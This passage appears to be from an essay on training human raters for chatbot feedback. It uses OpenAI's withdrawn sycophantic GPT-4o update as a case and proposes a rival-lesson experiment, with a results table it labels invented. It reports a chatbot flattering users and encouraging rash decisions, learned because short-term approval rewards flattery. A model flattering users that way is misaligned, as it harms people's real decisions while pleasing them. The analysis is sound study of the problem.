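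Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

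A thumbs-up is close to an untaught preference label, because the user giving it knows what she enjoyed, has read no guidelines and has nobody to please. But she may enjoy an answer that encourages a bad decision, and she can't yet tell how the decision will turn out. So if a lesson taught raters to reward flattery, a chatbot trained on their labels might still do very well in a short test with users.

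The episode offers some evidence for taught judgment. The testers were experienced model designers who had, in OpenAI's words, "internalized the Model Spec", its document on how its models should behave. They were about as thoroughly taught as raters can be, and they noticed something that users had missed. But OpenAI judged the launch a mistake partly because the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the testers and the final verdict shared a standard. The verdict is more convincing because people with very different standards would also object to a chatbot that encourages rash decisions. Even so, this is one case, and companies seldom publish accounts of the times when testers had a bad feeling and nothing was wrong.

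OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. A better outcome test for teaching sets would be to ask users twice, right after the conversation and a month later. The woman who asked about moving might love the warm answer at first and feel differently after signing a lease at the wrong rent. By then she will know things that no rater could, though her second opinion still isn't ground truth, since she may blame the chatbot for bad luck.

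One winner would not suit everybody either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that no single default can capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

### An experiment with rival lessons

Designers usually compare raters' labels before and after one lesson. This can't show whether the raters improved or only conformed, because both would move the labels in the same direction. Using two lessons that push the labels in opposite directions could distinguish improvement from conformity.

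Suppose researchers randomly assign 600 volunteers to four groups of 150 to label chatbot answers. One group receives a lesson that favours warm answers and another a lesson that favours blunt ones, each written by people who believe in that style. Both lessons also tell raters to read to the end and check figures. The third group learns only how to look things up and spot contradictions, not which answers to prefer. The fourth practises labelling for the same length of time without an answer key, so that it has as much experience of the task as the others.

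All the raters then judge the same new pairs of answers. The researchers draw these at random from real conversations, so that the people who wrote the lessons can't pick pairs that favour their own. They add some pairs in which one answer contains a false figure, and others in which the answers differ only in tone. Raters see some pairs again later with the answers in the opposite order, and they mark which answers they find acceptable as well as which they prefer.

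If W, B and U are the results for the warm, blunt and untaught groups, the researchers can calculate

shared change = (W + B)/2 − U

gap between lessons = W − B

The table shows what they might find, with invented numbers.

| | Untaught | Warm lesson | Blunt lesson | Shared change | Gap between lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the answer with the false figure | 55% | 78% | 72% | +20 | 6 |
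| Prefers the warm answer when only tone differs | 60% | 92% | 26% | −1 | 66 |

In this example, raters became better at catching errors whichever side taught them, so their teachers' taste can't explain much of the improvement. Their preferences on tone shifted toward whatever the lesson favored. Both changes happened in the same people within the same hour, and a before-and-after study of the warm lesson alone would have shown error-catching and preference for warmth both rising, which would have looked encouraging. The group that learned only how to check things would show whether designers could have improved error-catching without changing raters' preferences on tone.

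The researchers should treat each person as one observation, however many pairs she labels. If individual percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference between two groups of 150 has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the 6-point gap in the table would be just distinguishable from chance.

A shared change isn't always an improvement. If both teams of authors like bullet points, both groups may learn to reward them, and the rise will look just like the one for errors. Outside judges can help check whether a change is an improvement. They should have plenty of time, know nothing about the lessons, and not know which group chose which answer. People who know the housing market could judge the figures, while a random sample of users judges the rest. If these users side with both taught groups against the untaught one, the lessons probably helped raters notice something.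 If 60 per cent side with the warm group and 40 per cent with the blunt one, the result shows only that users' tastes differ.

Six weeks later, after the raters had received their final payment, a different team would test all four groups again. The researchers could also train a reward model on each group's labels, use each model to train an otherwise identical chatbot, and ask outsiders about the chatbots on the day they used them and again a month later. This part would be expensive, and the results would be noisy because a chatbot's behaviour depends on much more than the labels.

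The designers should write down in advance which results would make them drop a lesson. Otherwise, they could cite a 66-point gap on tone as evidence that their raters are highly trainable.
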